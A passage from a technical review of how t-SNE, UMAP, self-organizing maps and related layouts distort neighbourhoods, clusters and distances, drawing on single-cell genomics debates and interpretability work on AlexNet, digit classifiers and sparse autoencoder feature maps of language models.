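This happens because points in high dimensions are usually closer to the mean than to each other. Two random points from a standard normal distribution in 2,000 dimensions have a squared distance of about 4,000, while the squared distance from each to the mean is about 2,000. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbor of most other points and reduces the affinity between points in the same cluster. The effect is strongest at low perplexity. For a perplexity of 1, Theorem 7 gives two datasets, one with no clusters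 and one with a silhouette score of 0.42, that t-SNE can't distinguish once each has a suitable extra point.

A single point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. Bergam and colleagues also tried the attack on t-SNE, using vectors that RoBERTa, a transformer language model, produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially constructed points halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map.

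### Whether a better algorithm could avoid this

In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study how well any method could preserve neighborhoods in a fixed number of dimensions. They represent a dataset as a graph whose links join neighbors. A good layout keeps linked points closer than some distance r and unlinked points at least αr apart. If α is 1, one can recover all the links from the layout. A smaller α lets some unlinked points be closer than r.

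They prove that for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions must grow with the logarithm of the number of points, even with a lot of overlap. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, it must grow in proportion to the number of points. For a typical graph with 2,638 points, their bound is about 176 dimensions.

A hub with many neighbors, none of which are neighbors of each other, illustrates the obstacle. In the plane, at most five points can be closer than r to the hub while staying at least r from one another, but in high dimensions thousands can. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean is such a hub.

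However, "almost all graphs" counts every possible pattern of links equally, and in a typical pattern each point is linked to about half of the others. Real neighbor graphs are much sparser. For sparse graphs the required number of dimensions also grows, but slowly. With 10,000 points, ten links each and α = 1, the explicit bound is only about 1.5 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a flat map. The theorem shows that no method can preserve neighborhoods in general, but one has to measure how badly a particular map fails.

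### What the maps do preserve

Some proofs also support t-SNE. According to Li and Mossel's summary, Linderman and Steinerberger proved that well-separated clusters contract during early exaggeration, and Arora, Hu and Kothari proved that such clusters end up apart on the map. Snoeck and colleagues see no contradiction with their own theorem, because a map can show which cluster a point belongs to and still get its individual neighbors wrong.

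These proofs assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, but the usual factor is 12. They also apply to the map at the end of the exaggeration phase, and Li and Mossel found in experiments that the final map can look quite different. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and others on real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show even after reasonable tuning.

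In one sense, the impostor dataset still contains the clusters. Adding a constant to all squared distances keeps their order, so every cell has the same nearest neighbor as before, the same second-nearest, and so on. Classifying cells by their neighbors would therefore give the same answers for both datasets.

Independent noise has nearly the same effect as the constant. If every coordinate of every point contains a little noise, each squared distance grows by roughly the same amount, and with enough coordinates this growth can be much larger than the differences between clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became almost equal, but t-SNE still correctly showed two clusters. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring the constant may help filter out noise.

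A low silhouette score is weak evidence that a distinction is unimportant to a neural network, because a later layer can multiply a vector by weights that pick out the informative directions and ignore the others. The plot shows that some points are consistently closer to each other than to the rest, but not whether they are closer by 4% or by a factor of three.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

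Biologists have argued about these methods for longer than AI researchers have. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. They measured the difference by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that a cell shares about 14 of its 30 neighbors. They also found groups of cells that were all equally close to each other and groups that were all equally far apart, but the two kinds of group looked the same on the UMAP plot.

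To show how arbitrary the shapes are, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. They measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them, and the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such plots are counter-productive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They also measured how well each map preserved neighborhoods, using 10 neighbors per cell. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbors predicted its type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA plot. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept more than 15% of the cells' nearest neighbors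 in the original data, compared with less than 5% for the other two.

The cell-type labels came from clustering, which could have favored methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions.

Their reply answers the elephant example convincingly, but it also confirms part of the complaint. The share of true neighbors was below 40% for every method, so most of a cell's ten neighbors on the map were not among its ten nearest in the data, though they were usually cells of the same type. Similarly, in a map of units or features, membership in a cluster would be informative, but contact between two particular points would be much less so. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses on the original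 data, and advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis.

### Measuring the quality of a map

The simplest check is neighbor recall, the share of each point's k nearest neighbors in the data that are also among its k nearest on the map. With 10,000 points and k = 10, random placement would give about 0.1%, so the 15% that Lause and colleagues report is far better than chance.

Recall treats a near miss the same as a gross error. Trustworthiness takes the size of the error into account. *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formula as

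T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rank(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers false neighbors, which are among i's k nearest points on the map but not in the data. The term rank(i, j) is j's place among i's neighbors in the data, counting from the nearest. With k = 10, a false neighbor that is 11th nearest in the data adds 1 to the sum, and one that is 500th nearest adds 490. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbors, which are among i's k nearest in the data but not on the map, and takes their ranks from the map.

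These scores look better than they are. In a large dataset, a random layout has a trustworthiness of about 0.5. With 10,000 points and k = 10, a map whose neighbors are all false would still score 0.99 if their average true rank were 110. Papers should therefore report trustworthiness with recall and the score of a random layout.

Precision and recall can also be defined using labels, as van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) do in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* for the affinities that t-SNE or UMAP computes before it places any points. A point's precision is the share of its total affinity that goes to points with the same label, and its recall is the share of points with that label that it is linked to. If precision is low, no placement of the points can reliably separate the labels. If both are high and the labels still look mixed on the map, the placement caused the mixing.

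None of these checks can detect an impostor dataset. Neighbor recall, trustworthiness and continuity use only the order of the distances, which is the same in the impostor and the original dataset. The label-based measures use affinities, which are also the same. The silhouette score and the histogram of distances do differ between the two datasets when computed in the original space.

A pattern should also remain when the method is rerun with other random seeds, perplexities or numbers of neighbors. The ICLR blog post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* does this check for activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA. The outputs of attention layers and MLP layers occupied different regions in every UMAP run, and they also separated in PCA plots. PCA is a useful second method because a projection onto fixed axes can shrink distances but never enlarge them, so it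 can't create a gap. However, the post's PCA plots show averages over many texts, which removes much of the scatter that might have blurred the boundary.

The same UMAP plots of LLaMA contained a few outliers far from the main cloud. Two of them, from different texts and layers, almost overlapped, even though their vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity of about 0.08). UMAP can therefore place unrelated points together even when it shows the main division correctly.

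### How continuous data can tear

Clusters may also appear in data that have no gaps. Chari and Pachter applied UMAP to the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. None of the maps recovered the sheet, and with some settings UMAP split it into separate clusters.

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) shows the same effect with even simpler data. It used 500 points from two overlapping clouds in the plane, which could have been plotted without t-SNE. t-SNE was run at perplexities of 5 and 50, and at one of these settings it broke the clouds into many small pieces, a problem that a larger perplexity generally reduces. It also pushed points from the region of overlap to the edges of the clusters, which made the two groups look more distinct than they were. When an extra point was moved gradually from one cloud to the other, its position on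 the map jumped as the point passed near the midpoint between them.

Such tears add little to the t-SNE loss because the penalty for separating two neighbors grows only like log(1 + r²), where r is their distance on the map. Moving them from 10 to 20 units apart adds about 1.4 to this term. In the older SNE, the penalty grows like r², so the same move adds 300. Calder and colleagues studied t-SNE in the limit of very many points and found that, when both the data and the map are one-dimensional, there is one smooth optimal map and infinitely many equally good maps with breaks. The position of a tear can therefore be arbitrary.

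### Reading gaps, sizes and distances

A gap in a t-SNE or UMAP plot can come from well-separated groups, from groups whose members are only slightly closer to each other than to everyone else, or from a tear in continuous data. To tell these apart, one has to compare distances between the original vectors across the gap with distances inside each cluster. If the data are continuous, some points on opposite sides of the gap should be as close to each other as to their neighbors on the same side. Plotting synthetic data with the same overall spread but no clusters, using the same settings, would show how much structure the settings produce by themselves.

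Clustering the original vectors is another good test, as long as it doesn't share its inputs with the map. Chari and Pachter note that common software passes the same neighbor graph to both the clustering algorithm and the map, so clusters that match the map's islands don't independently confirm them. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues clustered the activations of a network that decodes radio signals and found no strong clusters. Consistent with this, UMAP showed a continuous band that followed the signal-to-noise ratio. When they ran UMAP first and clustered its output, the number of clusters usually rose and the results became erratic.

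The size of a cluster on the map depends little on how varied its members are. If we stretch a well-separated cluster to ten times its width, t-SNE gives its points bandwidths ten times as large, so their affinities stay the same and the cluster is drawn at the same size. A cluster with more points usually takes up more room because the points repel each other. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists failure to capture differences in density as a known fault of both t-SNE and UMAP.

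Distances between clusters are even less reliable. Points in different clusters have affinities near zero, so the data barely constrain the distance between the clusters. Islam and Fleischer find that in UMAP this distance depends mainly on the repulsive force. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites several earlier warnings against interpreting these distances at all.

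t-SNE distorts the positions of isolated points most. A point's affinities add up to 1 however far away it is, so t-SNE always pulls it toward other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a t-SNE layout of a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, and in practice it was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

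## Self-organizing maps and other layouts fitted to a trained network

A self-organizing map (SOM), a method Teuvo Kohonen published in 1982, places items on a fixed grid, whereas t-SNE and UMAP can place them anywhere in the plane. Each square of the grid holds a prototype, a vector with as many entries as the data vectors. Training adjusts the prototypes until they cover the data and adjacent ones resemble each other. Each item then goes in the square whose prototype is closest to it.

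### One update, with numbers

For each data vector x, the algorithm finds the best-matching prototype, which is the one nearest to x. It then moves every prototype m on the grid part of the way toward x:

m ← m + L · exp(−D² / 2σ²) · (x − m)

Here L is the learning rate, D is the distance on the grid between the prototype's square and the winning square, and σ is the neighborhood radius. For the winner, D is 0, so it moves by the full fraction L.

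Suppose a map has three prototypes in a row, A, B and C. The input is (10, 10), the learning rate is 0.5 and the radius is 1.

| Prototype | Squares from winner | Before | Distance to input | Fraction moved | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (8, 6) | 4.5 | 0.50 | (9, 8) |
| B | 1 | (2, 0) | 12.8 | 0.30 | (4.4, 3.0) |
| C | 2 | (0, 10) | 10.0 | 0.07 | (0.7, 10) |

C starts closer to the input than B does, but B moves much further because its square is next to A's. The distance between A and B falls from 8.5 to 6.8. The rule does not depend on whether A and B had anything in common beforehand.

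The radius shrinks during training, so that the map first settles its overall arrangement and then its details. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, started with a radius of 10 on a 20 by 20 grid. At first, a prototype ten squares from the winner moved 61% as large a fraction of the way as the winner did. Halfway through the 100 passes over the data, the figure was 14%. By the last pass, the radius was so small that even adjacent prototypes hardly moved. (The paper describes the decline as exponential, but its formula is a straight line.)

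### Why smoothness is not a finding

At a constant radius, a prototype settles where the pulls on it cancel out. This is a weighted average of the data,

m = Σₓ h(x) · x / Σₓ h(x), with h(x) = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D is now the distance from the prototype's square to the square that wins x. Two adjacent prototypes average the same data with nearly the same weights, so they come out alike. It is the same effect as smoothing the verb-noun maps. Suppose that all squares win equally many inputs, and that the inputs won by different squares are unrelated. Away from the edges, adjacent prototypes then have a correlation of exp(−1/4σ²), which is 0.78 for a radius of 1 and 0.99 for a radius of 5.

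As the radius shrinks toward zero, each prototype can specialize in its own inputs, but it starts from the smooth arrangement produced by the wider radius. Doshi and Konkle found that prototypes farther apart on the grid were less similar, as they say one should expect from the update rule.

Any preference colored onto the map also varies smoothly. Doshi and Konkle define a square's response to an image as the dot product of its prototype with the image's feature vector. A square's preference for animals over objects is therefore m · (a − o), where m is its prototype and a and o are the average feature vectors of the animal and object images. Two squares with prototypes m and m′ differ by (m − m′) · (a − o), which is small whenever the prototypes are similar. The same is true of any other contrast, even one between two random halves of the images. A smooth map of animal preference is therefore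 no evidence that animals matter to the network, though the strength of the preferences and the relative positions of the zones can be.

### A map of objects from an image classifier

Neuroscientists disagree about why the human visual cortex has regions that respond to faces or to scenes. The regions could be separate modules, or they could be places on one continuous map of visual features. Doshi and Konkle wanted to know whether a single map could account for them.

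They used AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, and took the 4,096 activations of its next-to-last layer for 50,000 images. AlexNet's weights stayed frozen. The SOM had 400 prototypes with 4,096 entries each. The prototypes started evenly spread over the plane of the data's first two principal components.

Doshi and Konkle colored the map using 120 pictures of animals and 120 of inanimate objects from a brain-imaging study. Squares on one side of the map responded more strongly to animals, and squares on the opposite side to objects. When the same pictures were regrouped by the real-life size of their subjects, preferences ran from small to big at right angles to the first division. They point out that most squares could instead have had only weak preferences, with a few strong ones among them.

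Neither division appeared when they fitted a SOM to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, or when they gave the prototypes random values. Only the first two controls show that the large zones for animals and objects depend on what AlexNet learned, because they apply the same algorithm to other features. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* gives further evidence that the algorithm doesn't guarantee an orderly arrangement. That study fitted SOMs to network models of several senses. The maps for vision, touch and hearing kept neighboring points of the sensor together, but other maps were disordered.

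The right angle between animacy and size probably depends a good deal on the SOM's starting positions. Doshi and Konkle cite earlier work that linked animacy to the main principal components of a late AlexNet layer, and other work that found real-world size along the second component in such networks. They started their SOM on the plane of the first two components, so an ordinary PCA plot might have shown much the same arrangement. In that case, the arrangement would still reflect AlexNet's features, but a SOM wouldn't be necessary to find it.

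Doshi and Konkle also tested "texforms", distorted pictures that keep an object's texture and rough shape but that people can't recognize. The animal-object map for texforms correlated at 0.93 with the map for the original pictures, and the size map correlated at 0.85. Differences in texture and rough shape are therefore enough to produce these divisions, without features that represent being alive or being large.

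### Face and scene regions

The test for faces and scenes used 240 gray images in eight categories and measured how much each square's responses to one category differed from its responses to the rest. Face-selective squares clustered in one part of the map and scene-selective squares in another. All 30 face images activated the most face-selective square more strongly than any non-face image did, and all the building images activated the most scene-selective square more strongly than any non-building image did. Both squares also responded most to their preferred category in a second set of 400 color images.

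As in the brain, the face region lay inside the animal zone and the scene region inside the object zone. The overlap between face selectivity and animal preference was 0.88 for the first set of images and 0.73 for the second, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means complete separation. For scenes and objects, it was 0.75 and 0.65.

The significance of these overlaps is less certain than the p-values suggest. Doshi and Konkle shuffled the selectivity values among the squares 1,000 times and counted how often the overlap was larger. But, as with the smoothed verb-noun maps, shuffling finished values makes the test too easy to pass, because two unrelated smooth maps overlap strongly by chance more often than two shuffled ones. They also report some p-values below 10⁻⁵, which 1,000 shuffles can't establish. A stricter test would leave the map unchanged and compare the face region with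 regions for arbitrary groups of images.

### Where the map differs from cortex

In the human brain, preferences for animals over objects and for small over big things vary along the same direction, from the outer side of this part of the cortex to the middle. Konkle and Caramazza found three parallel zones there, for big objects, animals of any size and small objects. The SOM has four zones because it also separates big animals from small ones. Doshi and Konkle found the same four-way separation in the distances between AlexNet's feature vectors, so the SOM didn't cause this separation.

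The SOM also has a localized region for cars, unlike the brain, and lacks the brain's region for bodies. When Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison, selectivity for bodies appeared in the same squares as selectivity for faces. The main patterns also appeared in maps with two to three times as many squares and, less clearly, in versions of AlexNet trained without category labels. An AlexNet trained on a different collection of images came slightly closer to the brain's three zones but still had no body region.

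Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured such differences in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*. They built a SOM with a grid of 200 by 200 squares from AlexNet's final layer, reduced to four principal components, and compared it with brain scans of eight people. The SOM had a similar number of category-selective patches, but its patches were larger and its maps smoother than those in the brain. Its face-selective squares were also no closer to body-selective squares than to place-selective ones, whereas in the brain face-selective areas lie closer to body-selective areas.

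Margalit and colleagues also found SOMs too smooth as models of the early visual system. On their measure of smoothness, maps of preferred edge orientation in macaques scored 0.68. A SOM fitted to AlexNet's first layer scored between 0.81 and 0.86, and one with hand-chosen features scored 0.92. They caution that they didn't replicate the earlier SOMs exactly, and that an exact copy might do better. The excess smoothness reflects SOMs more than AlexNet, since the neighborhood radius is a setting.

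### Prototypes are not neurons

Doshi and Konkle's map of a 4,096-neuron layer has 400 squares. Each square represents a prototype rather than a neuron. A prototype is a new vector with one weight for every neuron in the layer. The "face region" is a group of adjacent prototypes that point toward the part of the feature space where AlexNet places faces. AlexNet has no such patch that one could switch off. One could remove the corresponding direction from the activations, but this would usually change many neurons at once.

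The map describes how the network's representations of images are arranged relative to each other, and contains no information about individual neurons. The algorithm uses only distances between vectors and weighted averages of them, and the responses are dot products. Rotating the 4,096-dimensional space would preserve all of these, so the SOM would produce the same map even though every coordinate would now be a mixture of many neurons. A SOM of this kind therefore can't show whether AlexNet has face neurons or where they are.

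### The same 128 neurons in eleven layouts

One can also lay out the neurons themselves. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) wanted pictures of networks that look like electroencephalogram (EEG) maps of scalp voltage. They trained a small network with 128 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They described each neuron by ten numbers, each the neuron's average activation for one digit minus its average over all ten. They aimed to place neurons with similar profiles close together.

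Such a profile describes a neuron only coarsely. Two neurons that respond to different styles of handwritten 7 can have the same ten averages, and every layout will then treat them as near-identical. "Related" here means having similar average responses to the ten classes.

Krug and colleagues compared eleven ways of turning the profiles into positions:

- a SOM with 12 by 12 squares, in which each neuron goes to the square with the closest prototype;
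- a graph that links the most similar 7.5% of pairs and is then drawn with simulated springs;
- PCA, t-SNE and UMAP;
- a particle swarm, in which one force brings similar neurons together and another spaces all neurons evenly;
- five combinations that start from one of the other layouts and then apply only the spacing force.

They colored each neuron red if its activity on a given digit was above average and blue if it was below, and filled the space between neurons by blending their colors.

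Krug and colleagues first selected maps by eye. A good map had to be round, have no empty areas and show continuous regions of similar activity for every digit. All the methods produced regions, but the SOM split sets of neurons that were active together into several separate regions. Krug and colleagues explain that a SOM has no penalty for placing similar items far apart. Its update rule only makes adjacent squares similar, so two red patches on a SOM may belong to a single group of neurons. Krug and colleagues trained their SOM for only ten passes with the software's default settings, so a SOM that starts with a wide radius, like Doshi and Konkle's, might split fewer groups.

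The t-SNE layout had a different fault. It left gaps between the neurons, and the color blending filled them in. For the digit 0, this enlarged the red region so much that most neurons wrongly appeared to be highly active. The size of a colored region depended on the spacing of its neurons as well as their number. Spacing the neurons evenly corrects this, because each neuron then covers about the same area.

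Only layouts that used the spacing force went on to the second round. Krug and colleagues then measured how much each picture changed when they blurred it or reduced its resolution, and they counted its connected red and blue regions. A good picture changed little and had a few large regions, although a single region would have been uninformative. They repeated each layout 100 times. UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by even spacing, did best for the 128 neurons, and UMAP was clearly better on the size and number of regions. UMAP with spacing also ranked first on every measure for a convolutional network, and Krug and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

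### Choosing a layout because it looks like a brain scan

All of these scores are computed from the finished picture. Smooth patches raise them, and none of them measures neighbor recall against the original ten numbers. UMAP with spacing drew the most readable picture by these scores, but they don't show whether its layout is also the most faithful.

The scores are still informative. Krug and colleagues included a baseline that placed the neurons at random and then spaced them evenly, and it tied for last place with the plain particle swarm. The same blending applied to every layout, so the better scores must come from real similarities between the profiles. Averaging over all ten digits also helps, because a layout that sorted the neurons by their activity on the digit 0 would look perfectly smooth for 0 but probably not for most other digits.

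The force that spaces neurons evenly removes gaps that UMAP may draw with barely any support from the data, but it also removes well-founded gaps. Two very different groups then touch, and the border between them looks like any other. The layout's outline is round because of the forces used, which Krug and colleagues chose partly because they produce a round layout. An EEG map, by contrast, is round because the head is round and the electrodes sit at known places on it. Readers who have seen brain maps may therefore mistake the layout's edge, center, and left and right sides for real places.

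### What the maps were still good for

Krug and colleagues mostly kept the layout fixed and compared pictures of the neurons' activity on different groups of inputs, which is a much safer use of a layout. Each neuron stays in the same place, so a difference in color there means a difference in that neuron's activity. The comparison would be valid even if the neurons were placed randomly, and the fitted layout only makes the differences easier to see.

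In one test, they took a network that recognizes clothing and relabeled 90% of the T-shirts in its test set as trousers. They then drew separate maps for the correctly and wrongly classified images of each class. The map for misclassified "trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which revealed the false labels. In a second test, they relabeled 90% of the zeros in the training data as ones, and the maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros were nearly the same. This similarity doesn't always indicate false labels, because it also appeared for sneakers and ankle boots, which the clothing network had trouble telling apart.

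Krug and colleagues also computed the similarity of the groups directly from the activations and used it to sort the maps. Someone could check labels using this similarity alone, but the maps also show which neurons contribute to it. In the clothing example, one part of the map stayed white for every group, so the neurons there never distinguished between groups. Krug and colleagues suggest that the network was larger than necessary or that some of its neurons never became active.

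Krug and colleagues also used the method to compare photographs of people from seven racial categories in an early layer of VGG16, a widely used image network. As a control, they drew maps for seven random groups of photographs. The racial categories were clearly easier to tell apart than the random groups, except for one category that could be mistaken for a random group. The result suggests which biases to test for in a program built on VGG16, but Krug and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove such a program would be biased.

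Their pictures of training need more caution. They saved a digit classifier after each of 1,875 training steps, computed the layout from the last version and used it for all the earlier ones. Shapes began to appear after about 20 steps and hardly changed after about 500. But the layout puts neurons together if they are alike at the end of training. Early pictures look disordered partly because these neurons aren't alike yet, and a layout fitted to step 20 might have shown clear regions at that step. The series shows how quickly the neurons approach their final behavior, but not when groups of similar neurons first form.

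A map can also arrange inputs rather than neurons. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) trained a network to predict from a painter's biography whether a major museum shows the painter's work. For each layer, he fitted a SOM of 15 by 15 squares to the activation vectors of all the biographies and counted how many landed in each square. He then counted one group, such as French painters, the same way and compared the two distributions using relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

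The whole dataset is a good baseline, because a dark area on the map for French painters means little if it is dark for everyone. But a group as small as the 151 French painters had to leave at least 74 of the map's 225 squares empty, and even 151 painters chosen at random would differ from the baseline. The measured difference should therefore be compared with the difference for random groups of the same size.

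### Recent maps of transformers

Researchers have begun to use fitted layouts on transformers too. *Simple Self Organizing Map with Vision Transformers* (2025) combines a self-organizing map with a vision transformer. Two maps of language models from 2026 use other layout rules, and in both, the rule accounts for much of how the map looks.

*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) sorts the neurons of each layer by their main characteristic and plots them as a "sandwich", with language on top, "archetypes" (abstract ideas that recur across topics) in the middle and topics at the bottom. The paper calls this self-organization and follows it in the language model OLMo-2-7B from 1 billion to 3,896 billion training tokens. The bands are continuous because of the sorting, which would produce them whatever order the neurons were in.

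The thickness of each band can still be a finding about the model, since it reflects how many neurons fall into each category. A second version of the plot shows these counts as a histogram, which doesn't depend on any neuron's position. Differences between models can be informative for the same reason. For example, in the Gemma 4 models, which also process images and audio, the sandwich appears only in the first layers. The reliability of these counts depends on how the neurons were assigned to categories, and the paper doesn't describe the method behind its neuron maps.

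*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps 36,864 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the small language model SmolLM2. Another language model wrote a short explanation of each feature based on the 16 passages that activated it most. A third model turned the explanations into vectors, and a variant of UMAP placed these vectors in the plane. Features with similar explanations are therefore close together, which makes the map useful for finding features about a subject. But neighboring features may point in quite different directions inside SmolLM2 and never be active together, and a vague or mistaken explanation puts a feature in the wrong part of the map.

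### Whether a fitted map counts as topography

Researchers who train networks to have a layout often object to fitted maps. Deb and colleagues argue that a fitted map leaves the network's representations unchanged, so it can't provide the benefits they expect from topography, such as representations with fewer effective dimensions and more efficient models. They describe the approach as reorganizing the units of a trained model. That description fits the neuron layouts of Krug and colleagues better than a SOM like Doshi and Konkle's, which creates new prototypes and leaves the units where they were.

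In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), Lu, Doerig and colleagues went further and classed SOMs built on a network's activations among models that perform tasks but are "not truly topographic". One of their reasons was that convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, which a brain can't do. In the milder version they published in 2025, Lu and colleagues say that these models can reproduce topographic features of the brain, but they still object to the shared weights. Binhuraib and colleagues, by contrast, list an earlier version of Doshi and Konkle's work alongside models that were trained with spatial constraints.

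The reply is that a description should leave its subject unchanged. Someone who wants to know how AlexNet represents animals would learn less from a method that altered AlexNet. Doshi and Konkle say they use the map to reveal the structure of features the network has already learned, and they don't propose the SOM as a mechanism of cortical development.

A fitted map can't support the claim that topography saves energy, reduces dimensionality or makes a network behave more like a person, because the network computes the same outputs with or without the map. It can still support the claim that AlexNet's features separate animals from objects more strongly than pixels do. But a region on the map doesn't show that the network itself has such a region. Lu and colleagues trained control networks without any reward for smoothness and drew them on the same kind of sheet as their topographic model,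 without fitting the positions to the responses. These maps had no smooth regions.

The two approaches can also be combined. Margalit and colleagues first fitted a layout to the units of an ordinary trained network by repeatedly swapping the positions of two randomly chosen units and undoing any swap that made nearby units less alike. They then froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again, with a penalty when the similarity of units' responses didn't match their closeness on the sheet. The positions could affect what the network learned only in this second training.

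## The "lobes" in maps of sparse autoencoder features

Maps of SAE features are also fitted layouts. They usually come from running t-SNE or UMAP on the features' directions, which are the columns of the SAE's decoder matrix. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They then used UMAP to put the features of three of these SAEs, which had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on one map.

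The map had many tight clusters, including one of features for Arabic script and another of features for base64, a code that writes computer files as letters and digits. Part of this clustering comes from features that repeat the same concept. The smallest SAE had one base64 feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. A map that combines the three SAEs will tend to show a feature next to its own finer versions. Even on a map of one large SAE, a tight cluster may be a single concept split into many features.

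In 2024 their company, Anthropic, described similar neighborhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, two other sights in San Francisco, were close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features split in a larger dictionary here too, with one San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million features becoming eleven narrower ones in an SAE with 34 million.

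UMAP can't have produced the shared topics, because its only input was the features' directions, not the texts that activate them. (In the map of SmolLM2 described earlier, the positions came from descriptions of such texts.) But people found these neighborhoods by browsing, which doesn't show how general the pattern is.

### Grouping features by joint firing

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested across a whole SAE whether features that fire in the same texts also have similar directions. They borrowed the word "lobe" from brain anatomy for a group of features that fire together and have similar directions. They call their analogies playful and don't mean them to be precise.

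Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and an SAE with about 16,000 features trained on its residual stream at layer 12. About 41 of these features are active on an average token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large text collection, taking up to 1,024 tokens from each and cutting them into blocks of 256. They counted two features as firing together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens.

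From these counts they computed the phi coefficient for every pair of features:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁ m₀ n₁ n₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither fires, m₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, and m₀₁ the number in which only the second fires. Under the root, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of blocks in which the first feature does and doesn't fire, and n₁ and n₀ are the same for the second. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if the features fire together exactly as often as they would by chance.

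Li and colleagues also tried four other measures. The overlap coefficient divides the number of blocks in which both features fire by the number in which the rarer feature fires. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does. Three made-up pairs of features, each observed in 1,000 blocks, show why the choice of measure matters.

| Pair | Phi | Overlap | Simple matching |
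|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires in 100 blocks, both in 40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| One fires in 100, the other in 900, both in 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Each fires in 10, never together | −0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |

The features in the first pair fire together four times as often as chance predicts. Those in the second pair fire together in 90 blocks, exactly as many as chance predicts, but their overlap coefficient is high because one of them fires in almost every block. In the third pair, simple matching is near its maximum because both features rarely fire. Of the five measures, phi gave the groups that best matched the features' directions.

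### The code-and-math lobe

Li and colleagues grouped the features using spectral clustering, which treats the phi values as link strengths and divides the network so that few strong links run between groups. This step did not use the features' directions. The researcher chooses the number of groups, so the number of lobes, two or three, is not a finding.

To identify what each lobe responds to, they then recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block of 10,000 documents, and sorted the results by document type. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and another for scientific papers. All five measures of joint firing produced a code-and-math lobe.

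These lobes correspond to kinds of document, as one would expect from counting which features occur together within 256 tokens. A feature for closing brackets and a feature for function names can belong to the same lobe without ever being active on the same token. The lobes also depend on the text collection, and a collection without code would probably have led to a different division.

Finally, Li and colleagues plotted the features with t-SNE and colored them by lobe. The lobes appeared as large, fairly compact regions. This is better evidence than the self-organizing maps described earlier, in which any preference has to vary smoothly. In the t-SNE plot, the positions are based on the features' directions, and the colors are based on which features fire together. If the two were unrelated, the colors would be mixed together, even if t-SNE distorted the distances badly.

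### Two tests that don't use the map

Li and colleagues ran their tests on the original directions. They used t-SNE only to plot the result, so a different plotting method would not change the test scores.

In one test, they grouped the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions instead of by joint firing. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how well a feature's group in one predicts its group in the other. It is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the average score they got after shuffling the labels of the direction-based groups.

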